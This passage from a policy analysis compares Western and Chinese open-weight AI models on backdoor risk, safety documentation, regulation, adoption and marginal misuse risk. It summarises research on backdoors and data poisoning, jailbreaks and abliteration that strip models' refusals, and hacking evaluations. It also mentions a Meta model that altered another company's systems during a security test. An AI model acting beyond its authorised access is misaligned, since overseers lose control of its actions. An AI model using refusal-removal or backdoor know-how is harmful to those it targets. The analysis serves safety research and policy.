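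A customer cannot infer what is in a particular set of weights from motive or law. Nathan Lambert, who works on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects in May 2025 that Chinese models were very likely safe and that there was no evidence of tampering. He also wrote that Chinese developers could never fully convince Western companies of this without releasing their training data. Willison agrees that closed training data is "the root problem", because without that data nobody can rule out that a model adds backdoors to the code it writes.

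That argument also applies to gpt-oss and Mistral Large 3, since their developers don't release their training data. A company that picks one of them over Qwen trusts OpenAI or Mistral instead of Alibaba. It may have good reasons for that choice, but it can't check the model's origins any better than it could check Qwen's.

### What fully open releases add

If a scanner finds a suspicious string in an Olmo model, a researcher can search the published training data to see which documents it came from. The researcher couldn't trace a string found in Qwen or gpt-oss, because their training data isn't public.

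Outsiders can also rerun part of the training. Souly and colleagues did this with Pythia, an older family of models whose developers published the code, the versions saved during training and the training software's internal state. They restarted a 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and added poisoned text. An auditor could instead restart the training with the original data and check that the result matches the next saved version. A match would be good evidence that the developer had carried out that part of the training as it claimed.

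This is expensive, and publishing the data doesn't make a backdoor obvious. A person who doesn't know the trigger would be looking for a few hundred odd documents among hundreds of millions. Attackers can also use the published sources to choose which websites to plant documents on before the next version. Still, outsiders can check published data, unlike a developer's promise.

Chinese laboratories could publish their data too, though for now the main examples of this openness are American. Customers who choose Olmo give up some ability, as no Olmo model was among the 25 strongest open models that Meinhardt and colleagues listed in December 2025. But Olmo could also help people test stronger models, because Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires a model that the auditor believes is clean.

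### Models with more than one origin

A customer who trusts only Western developers may still end up using a model built on a Chinese one, such as Rakuten AI 3.0 (DeepSeek V3) or Cursor's Composer 2 (Kimi K2.5). The Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies* points out that most people who use Chinese models inside Western products never notice.

Rakuten and Anysphere did their own training on top of existing models, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that ordinary further training doesn't reliably remove any backdoor. Behaviour that is less deliberate than a backdoor can also carry over. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Llama, an American model, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and its bias on sensitive subjects was often more extreme than R1's. But when CTGT distilled a DeepSeek model, it found that the censorship had not carried over.

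American models also influence Chinese ones. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of having distilled versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that DeepSeek V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. That would be a harmless trait picked up from another company's output, but nobody knows how much else a model picks up this way.

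If the base model is public, a customer with the fine-tuned weights can examine the second developer's changes separately. For example, anyone could compare Rakuten's weights with DeepSeek V3's, using a method like the one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, to look for signs that Rakuten's training had added a backdoor. Any backdoor DeepSeek had put in V3 would be in both sets of weights, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it. A customer who only uses Composer 2 through Cursor has no weights to compare.

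## What developers publish and promise about safety

Customers who can't search a model's weights for hidden behaviour can still look at what the developer published about the model and what the developer did before releasing it. American laboratories have a better reputation than Chinese ones here, but they earned most of it with closed models, which nobody can download. Among open-weight developers, OpenAI documented gpt-oss far more thoroughly than the main Chinese companies documented their models. France's Mistral has published about as little as the Chinese companies, and Meta, Google and Nvidia fall in between.

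### What each developer has published

A frontier safety framework covers a whole company, while a model card or technical report covers a single release and should show whether the developer tested that model for risks such as helping users make biological weapons.

The table covers one open release from each main developer. "None known" means that the company hasn't published anything of that kind, though it may have run tests privately.

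| Developer and release | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing before the weights came out | Tests after alteration | Condition for withholding weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | None known | None at release | None known | None known | None known |
| Alibaba Qwen3, April 2025 | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |
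| MiniMax M2, October 2025 | None known | None known | None known | None known | None beyond a joint pledge |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | None known | None at release | None known | None known | None known |
| Z.ai GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None known | Hacking scores | Selected security partners | None known | None; a two-week delay |
| Google Gemma 3, March 2025 | Yes, since 2024 | Harmful substances, in brief | None known | None known | General rule for all its models |
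| Meta Llama 4, April 2025 | Yes, since February 2025 | Chemical, biological, hacking | None known | None known | "High" risk on its own scale |
| OpenAI gpt-oss, August 2025 | Yes, since 2023 | Biology, hacking | SecureBio, plus reviewers of the method | Yes | Implied: altered model reaching "High" |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | None known | None known | None known | None known | None beyond a joint pledge |
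| Nvidia Nemotron 3, December 2025 | Yes, since 2025 | None known | None known | None known | Unclear |
| Thinking Machines Inkling, 2026 | A release policy | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Material added risk; access in stages |

Only OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested what an attacker could get out of their models by altering them. OpenAI also asked outsiders to criticise its method. These reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reported acting on 11, including most of those they had marked urgent. A sceptic could reasonably question the other 11, but no Chinese developer has published enough about its tests to allow similar scrutiny.

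Meta has the clearest written rule. Under its Frontier AI Framework, it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. If a model would significantly help an attacker without going that far, Meta would keep it inside the company until it had reduced the risk. A model no longer meets the "uniquely" condition once a Chinese laboratory has published one that could enable the same catastrophe. Meta's strictest threshold therefore shifts as other developers release more capable models, as does OpenAI's test of marginal risk.

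Google tested whether Gemma 3 could help someone make harmful substances and reported a low level of risk. It gave the result in about a sentence, so customers have to trust it without seeing the details of the test.

### Western and Chinese releases with thin documentation

When Mistral released Mistral 7B in September 2023, it openly acknowledged in the model card that the model had no moderation mechanisms and said the company hoped to work with the community on guardrails. Mistral's newer models are much more capable, but its public description of Mistral Large 3 is mostly about performance and how to run the model. Besides having little safety documentation, Mistral's models have shown weak refusals in tests. In Peking University's audit, Mistral-Small refused none of the requests for toxin designs, and in *InfoOps Bench* the small Ministral models complied most often with requests to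 write propaganda.

Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation, so outside researchers did one after the weights were public. Outside testing came earlier for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI reported on it in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking skill on a single benchmark.

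Moonshot released the weights and a technical report after the institutes found that K3 would attempt offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot had a reasonable case for the release, because on 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on 20 on average. A company with a safety framework could have set a limit beforehand and then shown that K3 was below it.

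DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper about training and performance. Eight months later, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek had added more detail, including safety tests. It rated the model's own safety as moderate and the safety of its hosted service, which puts a filter around the model, as better. A company that downloads R1 doesn't get that filter. The delay suggests that DeepSeek could have published such tests in January but that nobody it needed to satisfy had asked for them.

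### The GLM-5.3 delay

Z.ai is harder to classify than the others. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web. Two months later it postponed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was, to the best of his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly done so (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026)).

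Z.ai was partly responsible for the problem. Axios reports that the company specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The model improved most at turning flaws into working attacks. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 such tasks, it solved 105 within two hours of computing time, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. Both models share the same base, so all of the gain came from later training.

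Z.ai held back only the weights of GLM-5.3. Customers could use the model through its paid interface and coding subscription from the launch on 14 August, according to SemiAnalysis, and Z.ai could monitor what they did. It also gave selected security partners access in controlled environments so that they could test the model and use it to look for flaws.

The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article published the next day. Interconnects' catalogue dates the release to 4 September, which would make the delay three weeks. The earlier date is more likely, because the article lists the sizes of files Unsloth had already converted from the weights.

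Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Only the training carries over to the downloaded model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

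Outside researchers have tested those refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favors Claude in the same way as CAISI's did. GLM-5.3's results are still poor, and the security company Irregular, a neutral tester, found something similar. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

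The two weeks probably did little for the model's refusals. KIberblick points out that outsiders can't judge what Z.ai achieved, because the company published no before-and-after results. The model card gives many benchmark scores for programming and hacking, but nothing about refusals or the security partners' findings.

The partners may have gained more. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills, and that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Those defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, while Z.ai's had two weeks. Two weeks is enough to patch some flaws, but many hospitals and utilities take longer to install a patch.

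Z.ai also put a safety condition in GLM-5.3's licence. A company that sells access to AI models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than $10 billion over twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause applies to firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, but to almost nobody who might use the model for crime. Z.ai may have included it to gain some bargaining power over its largest potential competitors. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese licences became more permissive during 2025, so this clause and Moonshot's revenue limits reverse that trend.

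*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Those models are closed, however, and a developer that intends to publish weights can only restrict access temporarily. It can still decide how long to wait and which results would make it wait longer. Z.ai announced a date but did not say which results would delay it.

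### What the companies have promised together

The most demanding shared promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed around the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk would be intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

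OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) were among the first companies to sign the pledge, and Nvidia and MiniMax were among four that joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, but Mistral, Z.ai and MiniMax had not. Mistral and Z.ai signed on the same day, so at that point the pledge gave European customers no reason to prefer Mistral to Z.ai.

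In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments under the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close ties to the government. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, tell users about a model's limits and support safety research. Much of this resembles the Western pledges. The main difference is that the Chinese companies didn't commit to defining an intolerable level of risk or to withholding a model that exceeded it.

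Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that publishes its own open models, wrote a stricter Chinese framework with Concordia AI and released it in July 2025. A model in the green zone can go into ordinary use, a model past a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled access, and a model past a "red line" should be suspended. In the tests the laboratory published with the framework, no model crossed a red line and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biology and chemistry, its researchers could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone.

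That work is evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers ignore catastrophic risks. It is weaker evidence about Chinese companies, because none of the five in the table has publicly adopted the framework. If Z.ai had adopted it, the company would have needed to decide whether GLM-5.3 had crossed the yellow line, and "controlled access" is hard to reconcile with a public download. Since late 2025, Concordia has also run a public monitoring platform that tests Chinese and Western models for hacking, biological and chemical risks and for signs of escaping human control. In its first results, newer models generally scored as riskier than older ones.

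The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a safety pledge with legal weight. A company can sign it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most powerful models must write a safety framework, report on each model to the EU's AI Office and make their safeguards robust against attacks, including fine-tuning. Western developers were split, with OpenAI, Google and Mistral signing and Meta refusing, citing legal uncertainty. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

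### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts gives each company a letter grade. The panel considers risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, planning for existential risks, governance, and how much the company discloses. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek scored much lower, with a D each, and Alibaba got a D−.

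American companies average higher grades than Chinese ones, but the grades are less helpful to a customer choosing an open model. They cover whole companies, so OpenAI's C+ mostly reflects ChatGPT and its closed models, and Anthropic publishes no large open model. Meta, the American company best known for open weights, received the same grade as Z.ai and DeepSeek. The index does not cover Mistral or Nvidia.

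The criteria also favour companies that publish policies, answer the institute's questionnaire and describe plans for controlling superhuman AI. The institute is not neutral on these matters, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In the summer 2025 edition, it acknowledged that Chinese firms may rely less on voluntary policies because they work under stricter national regulation. That could lower a Chinese company's score without making its models any less safe.

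SaferAI, the non-profit where Henry Papadatos works, grades only the frameworks. It used 65 criteria to compare the twelve that companies had published after Seoul with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. SaferAI wants stricter rules for companies, so it deliberately sets a high bar, but a framework that scores 35% leaves out a lot by any standard. The comparison excludes Chinese companies because they had no frameworks to grade.

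A high score can also mislead because SaferAI grades what a company has written. A company could write an excellent framework for its closed models and then publish the weights of a smaller model without running the tests.

### What governments require

Chinese law requires more of Chinese developers than American law does, but mostly about content. The technical standard behind the security assessment for public chatbots requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a bank of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a bank of questions it should answer. This may help explain why the Chinese models on *ELBench* were so strict about forbidden requests but easier to trick. A developer training a model to pass a fixed test has little reason to prepare it for tricks that the test doesn't include.

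The Next Web reports that Stanford's Graham Webster sees Chinese rules as aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. The rules also don't cover a model file that Alibaba posts on Hugging Face. This could change. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk that touched on existential dangers, according to Trivium China, and Kendra Schaefer expects much more regulation.

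The United States reviews its strongest closed models before release under a voluntary programme, though a company that declines can face export controls, as Anthropic did in June. Open models are apparently exempt, including those from Meta and Reflection as well as Alibaba. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy attributes the exemption to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to stop the government from restricting Chinese models.

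The open models CAISI tests are mainly Chinese, and it usually has to wait until the weights are public. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the release, and published one of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face. A Western open model may reach American customers without any government test before or after release.

A California law fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier AI to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law applies to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It makes no exception for open weights, but it requires a safety report for a release only if that model's training exceeded the same computing threshold. Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, almost certainly falls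 far below it.

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, including Chinese developers. It exempts models with open licences from some of the paperwork, but under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it restricts large users or makes them get separate permission. By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 probably don't qualify for the exemption, while Beam 1.0 and DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models probably do.

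The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The developers of those models, open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Many Chinese models may fall just short of the line because their designs are so economical. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion for each token. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six operations by the active parameters and the number of tokens. If Z.ai trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but realistic figure, the total would be

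6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 28% below the threshold before counting the later training. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and an open model with GLM-5.3's hacking scores would be a natural candidate.

People who remove a model's refusals usually have no obligations under these EU rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses at least about a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals by abliteration takes a tiny fraction of that.

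### Whether a document has ever changed a release

A safety framework is most useful when it makes a company do something it would otherwise not have done. Among open releases, OpenAI's gpt-oss comes closest to an example. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the model about a week before its planned launch to allow for more safety tests. OpenAI already had a scale of dangerous capabilities, so it could test whether an altered version of gpt-oss reached the "High" level. It concluded that the altered model stayed below that level and published gpt-oss on 5 August. The framework and the tests affected when gpt-oss came out, and might have changed what OpenAI did if the result had been worse, but they didn't stop a release.

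Z.ai's delay was about as long, though no framework required it. That counts in the company's favour, but it also means that customers and regulators have nothing to consult if they want to know whether GLM-5.4 will come out on schedule.

Three other Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, have reduced their models' hacking skills. Ding and Anderson link these cuts to an export ban that Beijing had proposed in a draft regulation, which is the most likely cause. If they are right, pressure from the Chinese government did more to weaken dangerous open models in the autumn of 2026 than any Western or Chinese company's published policy.

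There is no well-known case of a developer on either side cancelling an open release because its own framework required it. This could mean that no open model has yet been dangerous enough, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines concluded about theirs, or that companies write thresholds they don't expect to reach or move them when they get close. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 may provide a better test. MacCarthy reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of the model, whose closed predecessor had altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta's framework requires it to hold back a model that would significantly help an attacker. To show that it had applied the rule, Meta would have to publish results for a copy of the model with the refusals removed.

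## Whether a Western release displaces Chinese models

Even if Meta applied its framework perfectly to Muse Spark 1.2, publishing the model would make ordinary users safer only if some of them chose it over a Chinese one. Nobody has measured this displacement directly. Researchers have counted how much people download and run each country's models. Those counts give a sense of how many users a Western release could win, but not of what those users would have chosen without it.

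### How much people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. The Chinese total had passed the American one in summer 2025. Developers also build on Chinese models more often. In February 2026 Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives, up from 10% in November 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 69%.

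About three-quarters of these downloads were of small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a good laptop. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax put together.

Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over a year, and the Manhattan Institute cites an American share of 36.5% from the same survey. Hugging Face also reports that models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so they can't all be shares of the same total. The total used for the 41% probably leaves out many models of unclear origin.

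Other evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to whichever model a customer picks and counts the tokens. Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens there in the first half of 2025, according to Park, who cites a CNBC investigation in Forkast. From early February 2026 they handled at least 30% every week, peaking at 46%. Fortune (2026) put the share at a record 58% by mid-July. According to Uren, the House committees reported that 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models. Most of those models were Chinese, but the 60% also includes Western open models, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures.

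Scientists also favour Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* looks at research papers (2026) and finds that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family of models. Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and gpt-oss in 0.7%, though researchers had less time to adopt gpt-oss, which is newer.

### What the counts miss

Lambert and Brand count a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches the same small model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Airbnb's customer-support version of Qwen could appear in the figures as a single download.

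OpenRouter's figures leave out developers' own paid interfaces, cloud platforms, private servers and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) points out. Independent developers are also overrepresented among its customers, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. Token counts don't measure how many people use a model either, because a programming agent that keeps rereading a large code base uses far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe.

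Private hosting is the largest gap in the usage data. Spending data from services like OpenRouter omits models that companies run on their own servers. The House committees warn that it could therefore "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, but it leaves out privately hosted Western models too. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2025 that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Chinese models because of where they come from, even on their own machines. A bank with such a rule would probably run Llama or gpt-oss privately. Private use could therefore be more Western than the use that appears in the data, but there is no good evidence either way.

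| What the figure covers | Chinese share | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Private copies count once, automated tests many times |
| New derivatives of those models, February 2026 | 70% | Models that companies keep to themselves |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, leading open models only, January 2026 | 73% | Everything sent another way |
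| American firms' tokens on OpenRouter, all models, mid-July 2026 | 58% | Everything sent another way |
| Open-weight choices in single-family research papers | 60.5% | Everyone outside research |

All five are shares of use at a single point in time. Even if they rose after a Western release, the release could have displaced Chinese models, because the shares might have risen faster without it.

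### Price and quality

The House committees say low cost is a major part of Chinese models' appeal and that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Sinolytics compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, which costs $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, which costs $25, or about 89 times as much.

These comparisons set Chinese open models against closed American ones. They help explain why a company would switch from Claude to an open model, but not why it would choose DeepSeek over gpt-oss, since any hosting company can serve either and compete on price. Chinese models also vary widely in price. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token hacking test would cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

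Quality is probably the bigger obstacle for Western open models. In the independent ranking the House committees used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures how far each open model trails the best closed ones at release. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier, while Ergo, an open model from Amazon, was 175 days behind.

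### What happened after gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss was a popular Western release, so it is a useful test. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of similar-sized models at the same age:

relative adoption = model's downloads after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after *t* days

A score above 1 puts a model among the ten most downloaded of its size. gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, released in 2026, scored 17 after a week and 11 after two months. By late May 2026, users had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, compared with a combined 19.5 million for the five Chinese models in the top ten of that size.

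But China's overall lead over the United States grew from 23 million downloads in August 2025 to 428 million by March 2026. OpenAI's open models had about 79 million downloads by then. If every one of those had replaced a download of a Chinese model, the Chinese total would have been about 1.23 billion without gpt-oss, instead of 1.15 billion. So gpt-oss reduced the Chinese total by at most about 6%, and probably by less, because some of its users would otherwise have downloaded Llama or nothing.

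Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, written early in 2026, said that overtaking Qwen in adoption that year "looks impossible overall", but cited gpt-oss as a reason to think that the United States could again have the smartest open models. The tenth place in the House committees' ranking suggests that the United States had not managed this by the autumn.

The later releases of 2026, such as Muse Glimmer in August and Beam 1.0 in the autumn, haven't visibly changed the pattern. In the week of 7 to 13 September, OpenRouter handled 127 trillion tokens, of which 61.2 trillion went to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). In the week ending 22 November, Chinese models received 111.2 trillion of 210 trillion tokens and American ones 19.2 trillion.

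These totals are too rough to rule out a modest effect. The November totals seem to cover only the nine most-used models, which leaves out about 80 trillion tokens, or 38% of the traffic. If Beam were the tenth most-used model, its traffic wouldn't be counted. The American totals also include closed models as well as open ones.

Even if use of Chinese models fell, a Western open model might not be the cause. Cursor, which may drop its Chinese base models, has helped train the Grok models of its owner, SpaceX, according to Mint. If Cursor moved to Grok, use of Chinese models would fall because of SpaceX's takeover and Washington's disapproval.

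### When a release helps ordinary users

For people who use a model much as they find it, the effect of a Western release depends on how many switch, how many start using open models because of it, and how often each kind of model harms its users. Let *s* be the number who switch from a Chinese model, *n* the number of new users, and hC and hW the yearly rates of harm with the Chinese and Western models. Harm might mean losing a password to a hijacked agent or acting on a dangerously wrong answer. Then:

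change in harm = *n*·hW − *s*·(hC − hW)

Suppose, with invented rates, that 10 in every 1,000 users of the Chinese model come to harm each year, compared with 6 in every 1,000 users of the Western one. For every 1,000 people who switch to the Western model, 4 fewer are harmed each year. For every 1,000 new users who would otherwise have used neither model, 6 more are harmed. The release therefore reduces total harm only if more than 1.5 people switch for each new user.

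If 300,000 users switch and there are 100,000 new users, switching prevents 1,200 harms and the new users add 600, so there are 600 fewer harms overall. With 300,000 new users, who add 1,800 harms, there are 600 more overall.

The break-even ratio is hW ÷ (hC − hW), which rises quickly as the two models' rates get closer. The table uses a Chinese rate of 10 per 1,000 throughout.

| Harms per 1,000 users of the Western model | Switchers needed for each new user |
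|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 |

If the Western model is no safer than the Chinese one, users who switch to it can't offset the risk added by new users, however many switch. If it is safer, the number of switchers needed depends on which Chinese model they leave. It might be small for DeepSeek's 2025 models, which were very easy to hijack, and large for GLM-5.2, which resisted hijacking better than the other open models CAISI tested.

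Some people who adopt a Western open model will already be using a hosted American one. If the yearly rate of harm were 5 per 1,000 users for the hosted model, 6 for the Western open model and 10 for Chinese models, every 1,000 people who moved from the hosted model to the open one would add 1 harm, and 250 people switching from Chinese models would offset it. Others will move from Llama to gpt-oss, which changes total harm only if one is safer than the other.

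Fast growth also makes it hard to decide who counts as a switcher. Downloads of the models Lambert and Brand track rose sixfold in the year to March 2026, so many people were choosing an open model for the first time. A start-up that picks gpt-oss but would otherwise have picked Qwen belongs in *s*, even though it never used a Chinese model. A start-up whose customers forbid Qwen belongs in *n*, unless it would otherwise have used another Western model. Lambert's point about companies that avoid Chinese models therefore suggests that some of a Western model's popularity doesn't come from displacing Chinese ones.

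The people who switch models for safety may also be the ones who least needed to. DoorDash already treats a model's output as untrusted, so a safer model would prevent fewer incidents there than the average rate suggests. A small firm with no security staff would gain more but is less likely to compare test results.

The formula leaves out benefits. A clinic that starts using an open model presumably finds it useful, and that benefit may outweigh a few extra harms, as it does with cars. The formula also leaves out people who want to cause harm.

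### Attackers and the strongest model available

Attackers can keep using whichever open model is most capable, so a Western release matters to them only if it is more capable than the models they already have. Its refusals would not stop them for long. Bot Mutiny, citing the House committees' findings, reports that researchers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

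The marginal risk of a release is therefore roughly the amount by which it beats the best existing open model at harmful work:

marginal risk = the larger of 0 and (*c*W − *c*max)

Here *c*W is the new model's skill with its safeguards removed, and *c*max is the skill of the best open model already released, which is the current limit for attackers.

A Western model could help an attacker by being cheap to run, even if it isn't the most skilled at anything. At the prices AISI used, $1,000 would pay for about 21 of its long hacking tests with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who sends automated attacks to thousands of small companies might prefer the cheaper model even though it is less skilled.

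AISI's July 2026 analysis gives an idea of how capable the best open-weight models are. It paired each open model with the closed model that did about as well on the same tasks, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, ranging from technical beginner to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

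Those two results give the estimate that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The seven-month end is less certain because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model may stall on a long attack because it loses track of the plan, not because it lacks the skill for the next step. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated networks, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI also warns that the lag may grow, since the April 2026 closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps.

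AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open model of similar capability. A Western laboratory that published the weights of its newest closed model would eliminate that time.

If Anthropic had published the weights of an older model, Opus 4.6, in July 2026, just after GLM-5.2 came out, the marginal risk would have looked close to zero on the short tasks. It would have looked substantial on the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so attackers would have gained a model that could go further into a company's systems.

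### Winning users without raising the ceiling

Skill at programming carries over to hacking, so a Western model that is clearly stronger than the best Chinese ones may win many users but also give attackers a better tool. One that is clearly weaker adds no marginal risk but may win few users.

A Western developer could keep its releases just behind the strongest Chinese open model. It could remove the refusals from its own model, compare it with the best open one, and delay release if its own did better. The delay might be short, since Kimi K3 appeared about a month after GLM-5.2 and got much further through the simulated network.

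The popularity of gpt-oss shows that a model can attract users without being the strongest. Most downloads are of small models, while large ones such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are the most capable models available to attackers. A Western laboratory could publish an excellent 4-billion-parameter model that competes with Qwen for the largest group of downloads but is far less capable than those large models. This seems the easiest way to displace Chinese models without adding much risk, though automated tests inflate the download counts of small models, so the counts may overstate how many people use them.

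Releasing models just behind the Chinese frontier only works while Chinese developers keep publishing new ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models from 3–6 months to about nine. Beijing's proposed export ban could also slow releases. If the Chinese frontier stalled, Western developers would have to delay their own releases or publish the most capable open models themselves. They would also have less reason to take that risk, since ageing Chinese models would lose users anyway.

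Another answer is to publish a strong general model with weaker hacking skill, for example by filtering its training data. Moonshot reduced the hacking skill of K3.1 Pro, which was still the highest-scoring open model on Raschka's index on 3 December. A Western developer could do the same and still compete. But Moonshot's reduction was modest, and further training might undo it.

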